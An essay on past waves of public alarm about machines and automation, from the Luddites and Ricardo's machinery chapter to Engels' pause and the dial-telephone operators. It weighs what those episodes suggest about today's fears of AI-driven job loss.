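# Past waves of public alarm about machines and automation: what they got right, what governments did, and what they suggest about the AI backlash

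## The episodes and the questions asked of them

People feared that machines would take their work even before there were factories. In Britain and the United States, this fear comes in waves that last some years, with long quiet periods in between. During a wave, newspapers cover it heavily, Parliament or Congress discusses it, and men sometimes go out at night to break machines. The best-known wave is that of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 and whose name is now a common insult for anyone slow to accept new technology. The latest wave is about artificial intelligence. *The jobs apocalypse* (The Economist, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans put their chance of losing their job within five years at 22% on average, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09.

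With each new wave of alarm about machines, writers look back at earlier ones and draw opposite lessons. Higgins (2026), in *Don't Panic*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls such fears "usually misplaced". He points out that most people once worked on farms, and that mass unemployment did not follow when modern farming got rid of most of that labour. An article in The Washington Times (2026) goes further, claiming that alarm about long-term unemployment has been overstated every time. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, also sees history as a reason for calm.

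Other writers on the same two centuries side with the machine-breakers. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that we should treat them as guides because they saw that owners were using the machines to take control of a trade and keep the proceeds. An article in The Nation blames the bosses and much of the press for the picture of the Luddites as ignorant men clinging to a dying past.

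These writers disagree less about what happened than their titles suggest. Higgins counts jobs across a whole economy, while the Brookings commentary is about who decides and who gains. The economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, cover both subjects. They conclude that the predictions of widespread unemployment were largely wrong, but that the harm to people who did lose their work should not be trivialised. Whether the fears were right therefore depends on which fear is meant, who held it, and when it was supposed to come true.

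### Six waves of alarm

Most of the argument draws on a handful of episodes.

| Episode | Dates | Machine | Who took alarm | What they feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | 1811–16 | Knitting frames, power looms, cloth-finishing machines | Knitters in Nottinghamshire, textile workers in Lancashire, croppers (cloth finishers) in Yorkshire | Lower pay, worse practices, the end of a skilled trade |
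| Swing riots | 1830–32 | Threshing machines | English farm labourers | Loss of winter work; cheap migrant labour |
| American debate | about 1927–40 | Factory machinery, tractors | Journalists, senators, labour economists | Output outrunning demand; lasting unemployment |
| American automation scare | about 1955–66 | Self-regulating production lines, early computers | Union leaders, members of Congress, activists | Factories, and then the economy, with little need of people |
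| British microelectronics scare | about 1978–84 | The microprocessor | Trade unionists, broadcasters | Mass unemployment in offices as well as factories |
| Robot scare | about 2013–19 | Robots, machine learning, self-driving vehicles | Economists, technologists, journalists | Computers taking over a large share of existing jobs |

The dates of the last four episodes are approximate, because newspapers and politicians do not start worrying on a given day. February 1928 is a fair starting date for the first American debate. That month the *New York Times* ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands", which History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* takes as its starting point. *Chasing policies, chasing jobs, chasing automation* (Holmes, 2024), a review of Jerry Prout's history of the American debate, recounts that D. S. Harder of the Ford Motor Company coined the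 word "automation" in 1946 after seeing new controls at an engine plant in Cleveland. By 1966 Washington's attention had moved to Vietnam and inflation, though nobody had settled whether machines destroy more jobs than they create.

The last column also simplifies people's motives. Mokyr and colleagues argue that historians have greatly exaggerated how far the two English risings were about machines replacing labour. In Nottingham, where the Luddite attacks began, workers complained mostly about low wages and working practices. In Lancashire the machines seem to have been a convenient target in a quarrel with employers. Only the Yorkshire croppers clearly set out to slow mechanisation itself. The Swing rioters were as angry about Irish migrants as about threshing machines.

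The machines smashed in the Nottingham attacks support this reading. A reward poster from early 1812, reprinted in Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, lists five stocking frames damaged at one knitter's house. William Lee had tried to patent the stocking frame in 1589, so the knitters were smashing a kind of machine their trade had used for generations. This makes much more sense as a protest against how employers were using the machines than as a protest against novelty.

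### Four fears and three outcomes

What people in these episodes were afraid of sorts fairly well into four kinds.

One fear is that there will be too few jobs overall. Economists use the term technological unemployment for joblessness caused by machines replacing workers faster than new work appears. In 1935, the American labour economist Ewan Clague predicted that industry would displace workers faster than it reabsorbed them.

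A narrower fear is ruin for particular workers. In the early 1470s the Venetian monk Filippo de Strata petitioned the Doge against the printing press, partly because he thought cheap copies of Ovid were corrupting young girls and partly, as Transformer notes, because he was a scribe and his monastery lived off hand-copied books. The second reason concerned scribes, not employment across Venice. The people at risk in this sense are incumbent workers, those already in an occupation when the machine arrives, rather than later generations who never enter it.

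People have also feared that work would become worse or degrading. Adam Smith warned in 1776 that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations becomes as stupid as a human creature can. Early mill workers complained of the factory bell, the fines, the locked gates and the hours. Mokyr and colleagues observe that these complaints are hard to reconcile with the idea that workers mainly feared having no work, because the mills offered plenty of work, but of poor quality. The argument over AI is also split between fears about the amount of work and fears about its quality. Nuno Teles, in Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), rejects predictions of a jobs apocalypse, so he could accept every employment figure in Higgins's paper without changing his mind. He expects employers to use AI to strip skill out of work and hold down pay.

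The last fear is of physical danger. An English book of 1837, compiled from parliamentary evidence on the factories, described workers with skin stripped to the bone and fingers missing. This fear is unrelated to the labour market and could be justified even at full employment.

What happened to workers, to the technology and to the law are also separate questions. Transformer's forecast that the AI backlash will fail rests on the observation that hardly any group of workers has ever blocked a machine for good. That observation is about the technology, and the opponents could still have been entirely right about what the machine would do to them. A backlash here means organised opposition that tries to stop, slow or regulate a technology, so worry without action doesn't count.

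Laws can also respond to unemployment caused by machines without restricting the machines. In the late 1920s, Senator Robert Wagner of New York worried about people he described as "technologically" unemployed. According to Holmes's summary, he responded with three bills, one for better unemployment statistics, one for a network of employment exchanges, and one for federal forecasting and planning. None would have required factories to give up machines.

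### Wrong about the total, right about the weavers

When a machine takes over a task, it affects employment in two ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour because the machine now does work that people did. The compensation effect is the rise in demand for labour that comes from cheaper goods, higher incomes and new kinds of work. Technological unemployment occurs when displacement exceeds compensation. Even when the two effects cancel out, the change can still do serious harm.

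In a simplified economy where all spending ends up as wages and every worker earns £100 a year, 1,000 hand weavers each weave 100 yards of cloth a year. Cloth costs £1 a yard, and the public spends £100,000 on it. With a power loom, one mill hand weaves 1,000 yards a year, and the loom, building and coal cost another £100, so the price falls to 20p a yard. People now buy three times as much cloth, 300,000 yards, for £60,000. That pays for 300 mill hands and 300 people who build looms and dig coal. The public spends the remaining £40,000 on furniture, beer and newspapers, which pays for another 400 jobs. The country has lost 1,000 weaving jobs and gained 1,000 others.

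The new jobs may not go to the weavers who lost theirs. The mills would rather hire a girl of fifteen than a man of fifty, and the foundry is eighty miles away. If 400 weavers find new jobs and the other 600 jobs go to people who had no paid work before, the number of jobs is unchanged and cloth is cheaper for everyone, but 600 weavers have lost their living. A weaver who said that the loom would ruin the weavers was right about those 600, although a pamphleteer who wrote that it would leave the country without work was wrong.

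The gains are large enough to cover the weavers' losses. Customers now pay £80,000 less for the 100,000 yards they always bought, while the 600 weavers lose £60,000 a year in wages. But nothing in the market transfers any of that gain to the weavers. With 100,000 customers, each gains 80p or a little more, while each ruined weaver loses £100, which helps explain why it is the weavers who break the machines.

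The total is also wrong if an assumption fails. If the public hoards its £40,000, the last 400 jobs never appear, and there is technological unemployment in the strict sense. If the savings take twenty years to turn into new jobs, the unemployment lasts twenty years, which for a fifty-year-old weaver is permanent. If the next machine can also make the furniture and write the newspapers, it is not obvious where the new jobs would come from. This last possibility is what people mean when they say AI might be different. Even Transformer, which expects the backlash to fail, allows that the gap between displacement and compensation is "maybe unbridgeable" this time.

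People at the time could understand all of this. In 1821 David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the day, changed his mind and conceded that machinery could make society richer and still hurt the working class, as the economist Paul Krugman has pointed out.

### What it takes for an alarm to come true

Much alarm is only a general mood, with no prediction to check. Scoring an alarm requires a specific outcome, the people it will affect, its cause and a deadline. Few alarms include all four. Mokyr and colleagues quote one that nearly does, from Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995), in which a union leader predicted that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's labour force would be enough to produce everything anyone wanted. This had not happened by 2025, when the thirty years ended, so it counts as a false alarm, meaning a specific feared outcome that did not occur within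 the time its holders gave or implied.

A forecast is a hit if the predicted outcome arrived in time and machines caused it. In his 1928 *New York Times* story, Evan Clark blamed machines for rising unemployment when the national rate was only 4.2%, according to History News Network. Five years later about a quarter of American workers had no job, so Clark looks right if judged only on the outcome. But Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, wrote in 1939 that the decade's unemployment had "little to do with machines". If she was right, Clark was wrong about the cause.

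People who score past predictions can also get the prediction itself wrong. *AI and the Labor Market*, by the pseudonymous Substack writer loveatarian, lists past scares to show that every generation has one. It says that John Maynard Keynes took technological unemployment for a permanent condition in 1930, but Keynes blamed "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes" and expected the trouble to pass. The list also includes the 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. A job at risk may never be lost, so anyone scoring the estimate should settle whether it was a forecast of unemployment before marking it wrong.

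Some harms also arrived without much alarm beforehand. In a 1995 survey that Higgins cites, 72% of respondents thought computers and the internet were at least compatible with their jobs, and only 24% had concerns. The internet then drove video rental shops out of business and contributed to the closure of the Borders bookstores. The table of six episodes omits this case because it includes only those where people were alarmed. It can therefore help show how often alarms came true, but not whether alarm is a better guide than calm to which machines do harm.

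The last term is the base rate, the share of past cases in which a given outcome occurred. If nearly every big labour-saving machine ruins some trade, whether or not there was alarm about it, then a warning that the next one will do so is almost sure to be a hit but gives little information. The Economist says that mass unemployment from AI would be unprecedented, in other words that its base rate is zero. A forecaster who relies on that rate alone will dismiss every warning of mass unemployment, including the first correct one.

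The figure also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. Krugman complains that commentators on AI rely heavily on the electrification of industry and neglect other episodes that deserve equal weight. With six cases, adding or dropping one can move a base rate by more than ten percentage points.

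## The view that the fears about jobs were wrong

No wave of mechanisation has yet left Britain or the United States permanently short of work. Economists who think the fears about jobs were wrong say this was no accident, and Mokyr and colleagues give the fullest explanation.

### Why the work did not run out

The machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced only a few human abilities. They supplied strength and dexterity, but they could not read, compare, calculate or make quick decisions, so a mill full of power looms still needed people to do those things.

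More machines therefore meant more demand for workers whose labour was, in economists' terms, complementary to the machine, such as those who mended the looms and oversaw the hands. A firm with several hundred hands also needed accountants, which a weaver working at home did not have. A century later, in the 1920s, about a million American men made machines, according to *Mechanization in Industry* (Jerome, 1934), a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research. In a typical factory, 3 to 5% of the workforce were skilled men who kept the machines running.

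New products mattered even more, because whole industries grew up around them. A handloom weaver's child could become an engineer or a telegraph operator, and nobody in 1815 could have forecast the telegraph operator's job. Mokyr and colleagues say that the economists of the time essentially missed the importance of new products. Nearly every forecast is biased towards gloom, because people can list the existing jobs that a machine threatens but not the new jobs that will replace them.

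Mokyr and colleagues argue that if someone as brilliant as Ricardo could be so wrong about machines, modern economists should be careful about announcing the end of work. Ricardo thought employers paid wages out of a fund of capital, so money spent on a machine was no longer available for workers. The criticism is a little hard on Ricardo, who by their own account thought the harm to workers would occur only in narrow circumstances and expected demand for labour to recover. Economists lost interest in the question, and by 1896 Arthur Hadley, later president of Yale, could answer the alarmists by pointing out that employment had grown conspicuously in the trades where machinery had improved most.

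The same reasoning turns up in arguments about AI. *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future*, a 2018 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opens with old warnings that could pass for current ones, then gives their dates. James Davis, President Coolidge's labour secretary, asked in 1927 whether machines would leave "a state of chronic and increasing unemployment". In 1962 John F. Kennedy called full employment under automation "the major domestic challenge". The article explains such fears by citing the economist George Terborgh, who wrote in 1966 that the people who hold them all assume production will outgrow what society can consume. It concludes that "labor markets have always adapted".

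Schlott, writing for Cato in November 2026, makes the broader claim that technology makes lives better. Cheap goods support that claim as much as jobs do, so it could survive a bad decade for employment. ITIF's claim is narrower and easier to check, but part of its evidence was an American unemployment rate just above 4% in 2018, which is weak evidence about the AI of 2026. ITIF also collected warnings about the whole economy. Warnings from cinema musicians would look better founded, since sound films cut their employment in American picture houses by about half, according to Jerome.

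Mokyr and colleagues are more cautious about AI than the think tanks. They recognize that machines may not remain limited to a narrow range of tasks for much longer, which would undercut the first part of their own explanation, and they call it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different. They rely instead on comparative advantage. Even if robots did every task better than people, the number of robots would be limited, and their owners would do best to use them where their lead was greatest, leaving the other tasks to people. People would then still have useful work, but it might not pay enough to cover the rent, and Mokyr and colleagues accept that some workers' wages may need topping up.

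### Does alarm follow the slump?

If machines were not destroying work overall, weak growth may help explain why people believed they were. Mokyr and colleagues observe that worry about technology has often come when growth was weak. The economist Alvin Hansen suggested in 1938, during the Depression, that growth and invention might be exhausted. Langdon Winner's book on technology out of control came out in 1977, in another bad decade for the economy. After the crash of 2007–09, many people again blamed machines for unemployment, though a lack of spending may have been a better explanation.

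People can easily mistake the effects of a slump for the effects of machines, because a worker who loses his job can see the new machine but not the order that a customer never placed. As early as 1886, the first report of the US Bureau of Labor called mechanisation the essential reason for unemployment in depressions, according to *The Media is the Measure* (Alexopoulos and Cohen, 2009). Alexopoulos and Cohen also counted 13 *New York Times* articles that used the phrase "technological unemployment" in the 1920s, 355 in the 1930s and 63 in the 1940s.

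Slumps don't seem to fully explain the alarm, because some of it came before the 1929 crash. In 1927, The New Republic's *Labor Response to Machines* described hundreds of craftsmen whose livelihoods machines threatened. Jerome's study began in 1923 with the opposite worry, that there would be too few workers. Congress had restricted immigration, and employers wondered whether machines could fill the gap. Before the end of the decade, people were asking whether machines had replaced too many workers, because unemployment seemed substantial even though industry was busy.

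The later newspaper counts also fit poorly with the idea that alarm rises in slumps. Alexopoulos and Cohen found 61 articles in the 1960s, mostly boom years, and only 10 in the 1970s, when the economy was much weaker. Journalists may have switched to other words, such as "automation". Even so, the safest reading is that a slump spreads alarm that may well have begun in good times.

The timing of layoffs does not rule out machines as a cause either. In a memorandum included in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics* (1931), the labour economist Ewan Clague explains that a firm installing new machinery in a boom lays nobody off, because it is expanding. When the boom ends, the firm finds that it needs fewer workers and dismisses some, and the slump alone appears to have caused the unemployment. Jobs may also disappear at an old-fashioned competitor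 hundreds of miles away that never bought the machinery and closes for what look like financial reasons.

### The American debate of 1927–40

American workers in the 1920s had good reason to worry. Factory employment peaked around the end of the First World War and had still not regained that level in 1929, although factories were making far more. A statement in *Unemployment in the United States*, from about 1930, claimed that output per wage earner had risen 11% in the twenty years to 1919 and then 53% in the next ten, and that this had eliminated 585,000 jobs.

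David Weintraub, an economist whose estimates Jerome reports, calculated how far the compensation effect offset the displacement effect in manufacturing. Output per hour of work rose by 48% between 1920 and 1929, so 68 workers could do what 100 had done before. Factories also made more goods, so they still needed 27 of the other 32. The remaining five had to find work outside manufacturing or leave the labour market. Weintraub estimated that factories, railways and coal mines together lost about 3.3 million jobs and regained 2.3 million, a net loss of a million.

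The farm population also fell, by nearly four million, as the number of tractors rose from 246,000 in 1920 to 920,000 in 1930. Jerome thought it debatable how much of the movement off farms was due to machines and how much to low crop prices.

After 1929 many things got worse at once, which made it much harder to separate the causes. *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, published in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine in March 1933, described a camp whose keener members blamed the depression wholly or chiefly on technology. They could cite a Chicago machine that made 40,000 bricks an hour, whereas a man had once made 450 a day.

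Clague had warned in his 1931 memorandum that it would be "foolhardy" to study the question during the slump, because nobody could separate the effect of machines from that of the slump. In 1935 he forecast that workers would continue to be displaced faster than they were reabsorbed. The forecast deserves some respect because he had helped trace what happened to 1,200 rubber workers after two factories closed. But the slump had not ended, so the difficulty he had described in 1931 still applied.

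Leaders in Washington made similar forecasts. President Roosevelt said in 1935 that returning production to its 1929 level would give jobs to only about 80% of the unemployed, because machinery had made industry so efficient. In 1937 Henry Wallace, the agriculture secretary, wrote that many of the unemployed "may never get jobs again". Alexopoulos and Cohen quote both men.

Edna Lonigan argued in 1939 that the price system, not machines, was to blame for unemployment because it kept new jobs from appearing. Lewis Corey, a Marxist writer at the opposite end of politics, argued in 1934 that displaced workers stay unemployed permanently only if production grows too slowly or nobody shortens the working week. He blamed capitalism for failing to match consumption to production. Neither thought that more productive machines alone could cause permanent unemployment, although Corey still counted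 technology as one of the most important causes.

Jerome, who had gathered evidence from hundreds of factories, took a middle position. He found no convincing evidence that mechanisation creates a growing number of permanently unemployed people. Distribution and services had expanded, and the census showed no significant fall in the share of the population with an occupation. He also noted that most labour-saving changes were small. Of the 356 reported to him, nearly two-thirds had saved fewer than ten men each.

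But Jerome did not dismiss the fear. Weintraub had estimated that manufacturing took about a year and a half to absorb as many workers as it displaced, even without a recession. If new machines keep arriving, some workers are always waiting for new jobs, so unemployment stays higher even though the individuals change. Jerome also suspected that mechanisation makes slumps deeper, because it shifts more of the economy into making machinery and other durable goods, which people stop buying first when times turn bad. If he was right, neither machines nor weak demand alone explained unemployment.

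Seventy years later Alexopoulos and Cohen tested the question statistically. Publishers bring out technical books when a new technology reaches the market, so they counted the new technology titles in the Library of Congress catalogue for each year from 1909 to 1949. They then looked at what happened to employment after an unexpected jump in the count. They found no evidence that new technology significantly reduced employment. Electrical and automotive technology raised it, and automotive technology alone explained almost a fifth of the variation in the unemployment rate six years later. New manufacturing machinery made no clear difference to total employment, perhaps because jobs gained in building and repairing machines offset those lost on the factory floor.

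This is good evidence against Clague, and the results held up after an adjustment for the unusual years 1934–39. But the evidence comes from only 41 yearly observations, and the effect of all technology combined was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. Averages for a whole economy also can't show whether the people hired after a jump were the people who had lost their jobs.

By 1937 output was back to roughly its 1929 level, but about 14% of the labour force was still out of work, so Roosevelt's estimate had been, if anything, too optimistic. The pessimists' mistake was to treat 1929 output as a ceiling. War orders then pushed output far beyond it. On the usual annual figures, which count people on government relief work as unemployed, the unemployment rate fell from nearly 15% in 1940 to below 2% in 1943. The armed forces took millions of those people, so the wartime figure overstates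 the recovery. But in 1948, with most of the soldiers home, unemployment was still below 4%, even though factories had kept the methods that made them efficient in the 1930s.

So Lonigan was mostly right about the cause, and the surplus of labour was not permanent. But the episode gives less support to the claim that labour markets always adapt, because the adjustment took more than a decade and required the largest burst of government spending in American history to complete.

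### What the adjustment cost

Mokyr and colleagues concede that while factory wages rose in early nineteenth-century Britain, the incomes of most home workers and independent artisans fell. Handloom weavers and frame knitters lost their trades after 1815, largely within a generation. Workers in the growing industries also waited a long time to share in the gains. The economic historian Charles Feinstein estimated that wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30% higher than in the 1780s, a rise of under 0.4% a year. Others argue that workers got even this increase only by working longer hours in more dangerous places. Historians call these decades, when output per worker rose but ordinary wages barely did, Engels' pause. By many estimates, pay took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity.

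It is odd, then, that Mokyr and colleagues also write that the Luddites' fear of impoverishment was "not realized". The fear came true for a frame knitter who was thirty in 1811, since he would have been seventy-four by 1855, if he lived that long. They can only mean that it was not realized for workers as a class, over several generations.

"The economy adjusted" is a valid reply to the people who forecast lasting mass unemployment, but it leaves out what happened to individual workers. Clague expected the surplus of older workers to disappear in time through "age and death", which lowers the unemployment rate just as new jobs do. According to Jerome, American researchers who followed displaced workers in the 1920s found that, at best, only about half earned as much in their new jobs as in their old ones.

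As early as 1767, the Scottish economist Sir James Steuart argued that machinery would disrupt work temporarily but raise productivity permanently. The American economist David Wells, quoted by ITIF, wrote in 1888 that displaced workers deserve sympathy and relief, but that the end result is always an enormous gain for mankind. On this reasoning, weavers ruined by the loom deserved help, but banning the loom would have made their grandchildren poorer too.

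This seems to me a strong argument for allowing machines. But it works as a defence of the historical record only if somebody actually paid the relief, and Mokyr and colleagues admit that the first industrial workers to lose their trades got little government support. People who hold this view also disagree about what relief workers should get now. ITIF wants better retraining, and rejects both a universal basic income and a tax on robots. Mokyr and colleagues would consider redistributing income to some workers, and perhaps having the state provide more food, housing, education and health care.

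## The view that the fears were right about the workers who were replaced

For most of his career David Ricardo thought that machines were good for everybody. As late as 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he retracted this view in a new chapter on machinery in the third edition of his main book.

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo concludes that the income of landlords and capitalists can grow while the fund that supports workers shrinks. He had earlier reasoned that workers replaced by machines would be hired elsewhere. If a machine quadrupled the output of stockings and people wanted only twice as many, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owner, wanting a return on it, would hire as many people as before to make something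 else.

### Ricardo's arithmetic

His example is a capitalist who farms and also makes other necessities. The man has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and necessities, which he uses to pay his workers over the year. He earns 10%, or £2,000, and spends it all on himself. One year he has half his men build a machine.

| | An ordinary year | The year he builds the machine | Each year after |
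|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Capitalist's profit, which he spends | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left to pay next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

The capitalist has lost nothing. He still owns £20,000, of which £7,500 is now a machine, and he still draws £2,000 a year, which will buy more if the machine makes goods cheaper. But at £20 a year per worker, he used to employ 650 people and now employs 275. Ricardo concluded that the workers' opinion that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

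Workers lose out in the example because the capitalist takes men off growing food to build the machine, which uses up next year's wages. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the Oxford economist Nassau Senior identified this condition, that the labour used to build the machine must otherwise have produced goods for workers. If the capitalist instead gives up his own £2,000 a year for nearly four years and uses it to hire machine-builders, the £13,000 stays intact and nobody has to go hungry.

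Ricardo knew this, and near the end of the chapter he admits that he imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, whereas real inventions come gradually and are mostly paid for out of new savings. He also allows that every class gains if the machine raises output enough. He opposes discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and take all its jobs with it.

The example needs other assumptions that Ricardo never stated. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reproduced his exact figures using modern production theory, but only by assuming, for instance, that the machine is no use on the worst land in cultivation, which keeps the rate of profit at 10%. They think the assumptions mostly serve to isolate the harm, so they don't conclude that it is rare. In their version, the lost jobs also come back if landlords' rents rise by £8,250 or more and the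 landlords spend the money on something workers make without machines.

Ricardo showed that a machine can hurt workers as a class, at least for a while, even when its owner acts sensibly. He didn't show that any actual machine had done so, and the clothier and cotton manufacturer in his chapter are also hypothetical.

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think real events led Ricardo to change his mind. He had heard the theoretical argument from the economist John Barton in 1817 and rejected it. He then entered Parliament, sat on a committee on poor relief, and lived through the summer of 1819, when troops broke up a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people at Manchester, many of them angry handloom weavers. That explanation seems likely enough, though Acemoglu and Johnson concede that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind.

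Ricardo's example does not explain why the weavers were ruined, however. In it, workers suffer because total output falls, but cotton output was rising fast. Britain imported 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1790s and 300 million a year in the early 1830s.

### Spinning machines, then power looms

Acemoglu and Johnson point out that employers base pay on how much one more worker would add to output, while newspapers usually report the average output per worker. An automatic mill run by one watchman has a huge output per worker, but a second watchman would add almost nothing, so the owner won't raise wages to attract one. A machine that takes over people's tasks can therefore raise average output per worker while lowering the value of hiring another worker.

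Pay can still rise if the compensation effect is strong enough. This happens when cheaper goods sell so well that the industry, or others that use its product, must hire more workers for the jobs the machine can't do. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new kinds of work, which did not become common in Britain until after about 1850. They also argue that workers who cannot organise or vote may get little of the gain even when employers want more labour. Before 1832, fewer than one British man in ten could vote.

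Spinning met the condition about sales. Early in the eighteenth century it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795, with power-assisted machines, it took 300. There was no good machine for weaving yet, so people had to weave all that cheap yarn into cloth by hand. Handlooms were cheap, fitted in a cottage, and were fairly quick to learn, so thousands of people took up weaving, many of them former spinners. Weavers remembered the last two decades of the century as a golden age, in which a man could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

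Then inventors mechanised weaving too. This time no neighbouring trade could take in the displaced workers, because spinning, the obvious choice, was already mechanised. The power looms needed some workers to tend and repair them, but employers preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Acemoglu and Johnson take their figures from the statistician George Wood, who compiled them in 1910. Pay is in old pence (d), with 12 to the shilling and 240 to the pound.

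| Year | Handloom weavers | Weavers in power-loom factories | Handloom weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | none to speak of | perhaps 480d in the best years |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | 240d |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 99d |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 56,000 | 75d |

These numbers are rough. Employers paid weavers by the piece, so earnings varied a lot from cottage to cottage, and some of the evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament and had reason to exaggerate. But witnesses with no sympathy for them described similar hardship. By 1818–25 a weaver's weekly earnings bought little more than a third of the food they had bought around 1800. By the 1830s weavers earned even less and worked longer hours, by some accounts 14 to 16 a day.

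Most of the fall in handloom weavers' pay came before power looms were common. This doesn't fit well with the usual account, given for example in MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), that the power loom spread between 1800 and 1820 and made weavers' wages collapse. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, against more than 200,000 handloom weavers, and the early power looms were hardly faster than a man. Even if each one did the work of three weavers in 1820, together they replaced the work of about 42,000 people, yet pay had already dropped by 141d. In the 1820s the number of power looms grew about sevenfold, to 100,000 by 1833, and pay fell by only another 24d.

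The worst of the weavers' losses came very quickly. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and less than 27 in 1816. The war with Napoleon ended during those years. Ricardo wrote in the same chapter that when a war ends, the state discharges its soldiers and sailors, who compete for work and push wages down. He wasn't writing about weavers in particular, but weaving was the sort of trade a discharged soldier could enter.

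The two inventions working together may explain the figures better. Cheap yarn drew far too many people into a trade with no barriers to entry, a bad peace cut what they could earn, and the power loom then kept their pay from recovering. Machines would still be responsible for much of the ruin, but part of the responsibility would fall on the spinning machine, which Acemoglu and Johnson treat as the good example.

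Some weavers stayed in the trade out of stubbornness, even though by 1820 a factory hand earned about 124d a week, a quarter more than a weaver. The historian E. P. Thompson, on whom Acemoglu and Johnson rely for this point, described a household that worked, talked, sang and ate together at hours it chose, and for which going into the mill meant becoming a servant. But the weavers also had few places to go. The factories employed only 126,000 people in 1820, in spinning and weaving together, and could not have taken in 240,000 weavers as well. The trade shrank mainly after 1831, to 135,000 weavers in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 by 1862.

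### Engels' pause and the quarrel over it

Engels' pause was a period when real wages grew more slowly than output per worker for British workers as a class, not only for weavers. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) named it after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class came out in 1845. On the estimates Allen used, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

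He thinks the pause in wages helped pay for the growth that later ended it. New machines made capital more valuable, and because capital was scarce, its owners took the gains. Profits rose from about 20% of national income to more than 40%. The owners invested a good part of their profits in more mills, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output.

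Nearly all of these figures have been challenged. Historians broadly agree that real wages were flat up to 1815. For 1815 to 1851, the economic historian Gregory Clark finds a rise of 51%, while Allen finds 25% and Charles Feinstein 21%. Their estimates of money wages are very similar, so nearly all of the gap comes from prices, and much of it has come from the weight they give to bread. Clark originally estimated that bread and flour took 18.5% of a working family's spending, where Feinstein had about 30%. Part of the reason, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, was that Clark had used a political pamphlet from 1734. He has since raised the figure, but his wage series is still the most optimistic of the three.

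Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, accepts Allen's wage figures but disputes nearly everything else. He puts the growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at 39% and, using Allen's own price index, the rise in wages at 18%. The gap between the two is then 21 percentage points instead of 34. With Clark's wage figures, which rise by 46.5%, there is no gap.

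Crafts also disputes that labour's share of national income fell, which matters more for the argument about machines. The cloth that weavers made was getting cheaper much faster than the bread they bought, and much of the cloth was exported. So wages could lag when measured by what workers bought but keep up when measured by what they made, and only the second measure shows how income was divided. Crafts puts labour's share at about 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860, while Allen estimates that it fell to 44%. If Crafts is right, profits grew mainly at the expense of landlords, and some of the gains that British workers missed went to foreigners who bought cheap cotton.

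Population growth may also explain why wages rose slowly. Crafts and Mills (2023), in *Considering the counterfactual*, estimate that the English economy could absorb population growth of 0.4% a year without wages falling before 1760, and 1.5% a year after that. They largely blame slow wage growth on the surge in births and survival that followed, which had separate causes. On this view, wages would have done much worse without machines.

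The collapse in weavers' real wages appears under every price index. The evidence for a wider pause in living standards is weaker. Ordinary living standards rose slowly for about half a century after 1780, and more slowly than output on most estimates, but it is much less certain that machines were the cause.

### The telephone operators

No one can trace what became of each handloom weaver, but Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, came close to doing so for American telephone operators a century later. These women connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its workers were operators. Around 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators at any one time, and because turnover was so high, as many as 15% may have been operators at some point.

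In 1919, AT&T began adopting the dial telephone, which let callers make local connections themselves. The changeover at an exchange, known as a cutover, took a few minutes, and in towns of fewer than 100,000 people it usually converted every subscriber at once. Local managers chose the date, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the town. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got the dial in December 1924. Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939.

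The study depends on this staggered timing. Lowell in 1930, for example, gives some idea of what Lawrence would have looked like without the dial. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers from company records and some 26,000 pages of old newspapers. They then used the full censuses of 1910 to 1940 to compare 2,845 towns and small cities before and after the change. By 1940, 261 of these places had switched to the dial. Early adopters differed from the rest mainly in size, which Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for.

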